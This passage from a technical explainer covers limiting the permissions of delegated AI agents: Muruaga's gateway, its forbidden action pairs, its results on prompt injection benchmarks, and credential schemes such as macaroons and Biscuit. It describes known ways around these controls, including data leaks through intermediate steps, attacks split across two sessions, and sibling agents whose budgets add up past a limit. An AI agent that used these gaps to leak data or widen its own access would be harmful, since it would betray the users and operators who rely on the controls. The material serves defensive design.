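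The proof allows reach to stay the same from one agent to the next, so Muruaga's default settings lower the ceiling by 30% at each delegation. In this example, the sub-agent would have 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 left, which is too little even for another shared document.

The theorem compares each agent only with those above it, so it doesn't limit what siblings do together. Suppose three sub-agents each inherit a consumption of 0.40 and each use another document that scores 0.40. Each reaches only 0.80, but the run has consumed 1.60 in total. To keep the whole tree under a ceiling of 1, the siblings have to share a counter or divide what remains, as they do with money.

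The theorem also covers only the resources listed in a scope, so it doesn't rule out indirect routes such as the build pipeline's access to the order database.

### Forbidden combinations

Narrow permissions can still combine to allow a harmful action. An agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send email outside the company can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Muruaga treats this as the confused deputy problem applied to whole sequences of actions.

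Splitting permissions between sub-agents doesn't prevent data leaks. Suppose one sub-agent may read customer orders and another may send email. The first reports the orders to the parent, the parent includes the report in the second's instructions, and the second emails it to an attacker. The data leaks even though each sub-agent stays within its small role.

Muruaga's gateway therefore keeps one history for the whole session and refuses any action that would complete a pair in *X*. Once any agent in the session has read confidential data, no agent in that session can send email outside. Some leaks avoid every forbidden pair by using an intermediate step, such as copying the data into an internal file and then sending that file, so the gateway can also forbid ordered sequences of three or more types of action.

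If every outcome the operator wants to prevent requires at least one forbidden pair of actions, no sequence of permitted actions can produce any of those outcomes (Muruaga's second theorem). This is because when an agent attempts the second action of a pair, the first is already in the history, so the gateway refuses the second. The gateway has to check actions one at a time, because otherwise two sub-agents acting at the same time could both pass. The same problem arises with a shared budget.

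The guarantee holds only if the list is complete. In tests on InjecAgent, a prompt injection benchmark, no data theft attempt succeeded with the full list, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed a single pair. Each test domain's list needed only three to nine pairs and at most eight longer sequences.

A complete list can still be too strict for some work. The web shop's support agent reads orders and writes to customers, so a ban on reading confidential data and then sending it outside would keep it from doing its job. The operator can lift the ban for a declared task before the session begins, but the rule then no longer stops the agent from sending one customer's order to another.

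An attacker can also spread the actions over two sessions, because each starts with an empty history. An agent could save customer data to its branch on Monday and send it out on Tuesday. Muruaga acknowledges this gap, and closing it would require a record that lasts from one session to the next.

### A test that inserts the attack

Most prompt injection tests combine whether the model follows the injected instruction with whether the defence stops it. Muruaga separated the two by having the test program insert the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker had taken control of the model. The test covered 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo.

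| Attack | Succeeded without the scheme | Succeeded with the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The rules on combinations stopped most of the data theft. A separate check, which compares each action with a purpose declared before the session, was mainly responsible for the reductions in destruction and manipulation. Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Fourteen of them used the same type of action as the task, such as creating a calendar event when the user had also asked for one. The other four succeeded because a pair was missing from the list of combinations.

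The scheme's main weakness is harmful actions that need only one permitted call. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of direct-harm attacks still succeeded, because the scheme checks types of action and resources but not details such as the recipient of a payment. Rules about arguments, like those in Progent, can check such details. In a comparison on AgentDojo that used an earlier version of Progent and hand-written policies, the scheme and Progent both blocked every attack.

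The scheme also reduced the share of user tasks that agents completed. Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks, that share fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated human approval. Banking tasks had the largest drop under automatic refusal, from 68.8% to 50.0%.

The inserted call shows that the gateway can block an attack even when the model doesn't resist it. This is useful evidence because an operator can't know how well the next model will resist. But each test inserted a known attack at a fixed moment, whereas a real attacker could spread the attack over many turns, mix it with legitimate work or change tactics after a refusal. Muruaga also tried 24 attack variants designed to get around the scheme, which blocked all but the one that used two sessions. But Muruaga designed both the attacks and the defence,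 so outsiders might find other ways around it.

Muruaga also wrote separate rules for each domain and corrected faults in them before the final runs. An operator's first list of forbidden pairs may have more gaps, and the experiment with one pair missing shows how much a gap can matter.

AgentDojo's tasks use a single agent, so these results cover combinations and declared purposes rather than delegation. The evidence on delegation is the proof and 99 scripted chains of two to eight delegations, all of which gave the expected result. Muruaga, an independent researcher, has published the code and data, but nobody has yet checked the proofs by machine.

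### What the credential records and what it restricts

A sub-agent also needs a credential that services will accept. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that the service at the end of a delegation chain has to verify the whole path back to the user, not only the last sub-agent. Credentials can help by recording who delegated to whom or restricting what the receiver may do.

The OAuth token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues lets an access token list all the earlier actors in the chain, as described above. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different protocol, claims instead that an exchange leaves no record of the earlier authorisations. Services may not preserve the list reliably, and the standard has no common rules for extending and checking it over several exchanges. A draft by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for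 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, proposes such rules.

Even with a complete list, an access token could carry all of the developer's permissions. An agent's program can request a narrower token, but the authorization server decides what to issue, and the standard doesn't require permissions to shrink at each exchange. A token can specify who may act for a user, but this doesn't limit what that agent may do.

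#### Macaroons

A macaroon is a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes how to build one from HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Anyone with the key can recompute the code from the message, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key.

For the dependency agent, the calculation might look like this:

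```
s0 = HMAC(root key, "credential 58")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "repository is shop")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "path starts with src/checkout/")
```

Each code becomes the key for the next line. The code host knows the root key and issues the first agent a macaroon containing the first two messages and the code `s1`. The first agent's program adds the restriction on the path, computes `s2`, and gives the sub-agent all three messages and `s2`, but not `s1`.

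The sub-agent can add more restrictions in the same way, such as read-only access. It can't remove the restriction on the path, because that would require `s1`. When the sub-agent makes a request, the code host recomputes the codes from the root key and checks that the request meets every restriction. Adding a looser restriction, such as "path starts with src/", has no effect because the stricter one still applies.

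A restriction can also require proof from another service, for instance that nobody has revoked the credential. This lets an operator cut off a sub-agent before its credential expires.

The main drawback is that only the service with the root key can verify a macaroon. If the code host and the package registry both had to accept the same macaroon, they would need to share that key or ask a common service to check it.

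#### Biscuit

Biscuit keeps the basic design but uses public-key signatures, as Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the credential but can't issue a new one. Holders narrow a Biscuit by adding signed blocks, which they can't remove. The blocks contain rules in a small logic language, so services don't each need their own format for restrictions. According to Clever Cloud's *Biscuit tutorial*, added blocks can't contain statements that grant basic rights, since these would let a holder widen the credential.

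| | OAuth token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow it | Authorization server | Any holder | Any holder |
| Narrowing requires contact with the issuer | Yes | No | No |
| What a chain of delegations adds | Names of earlier actors, if the server includes them | Restrictions | Restrictions |
| Who can verify it | Depends on the token format | Services with the root key | Anyone with the public key |

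Macaroons and Biscuits let a holder narrow access but don't require it. If the dependency agent's program gives a sub-agent an unchanged copy of its token, the sub-agent has all of its parent's access. The launcher should therefore add the restrictions for each sub-task itself, as Muruaga's software does when it combines the parent's scope with the sub-agent's role. Surapani and colleagues describe narrowing access at every delegation as an idea shared by a few early sources, not yet a settled consensus.

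#### Why money needs a ledger

A credential can carry a limit such as "at most $4", but it can't keep track of spending. If the sub-agent gives copies to three helpers, each copy allows $4 of spending. The dependency agent's program could also create ten $4 credentials without contacting anyone. Each would be narrower than the original $20 credential, but together they would allow $40.

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines narrowing with a gateway that checks whether tokens are still valid. A supervisor's token covers one action on one resource, and a worker's token must cover the same action and resource. The worker may have no more calls or time than the supervisor, and must have less room for further delegation. At each call, the gateway follows the chain back to the original token, checking the signatures and whether any token in the chain has been revoked. Revoking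 the supervisor's token therefore also stops the worker, which an ordinary OAuth exchange doesn't guarantee.

But the rule for the number of calls compares each worker only with its supervisor. If a supervisor with ten calls starts three workers, it can give each of them ten without breaking the rule, and together they could make 30. So the gateway also has to deduct each worker's share from the supervisor's allowance when it approves the delegation. The web shop's launcher can let an agent narrow its sub-agents' permissions on its own, but the launcher has to register every division of the $20 with the gateway before the sub-agents make their first calls.
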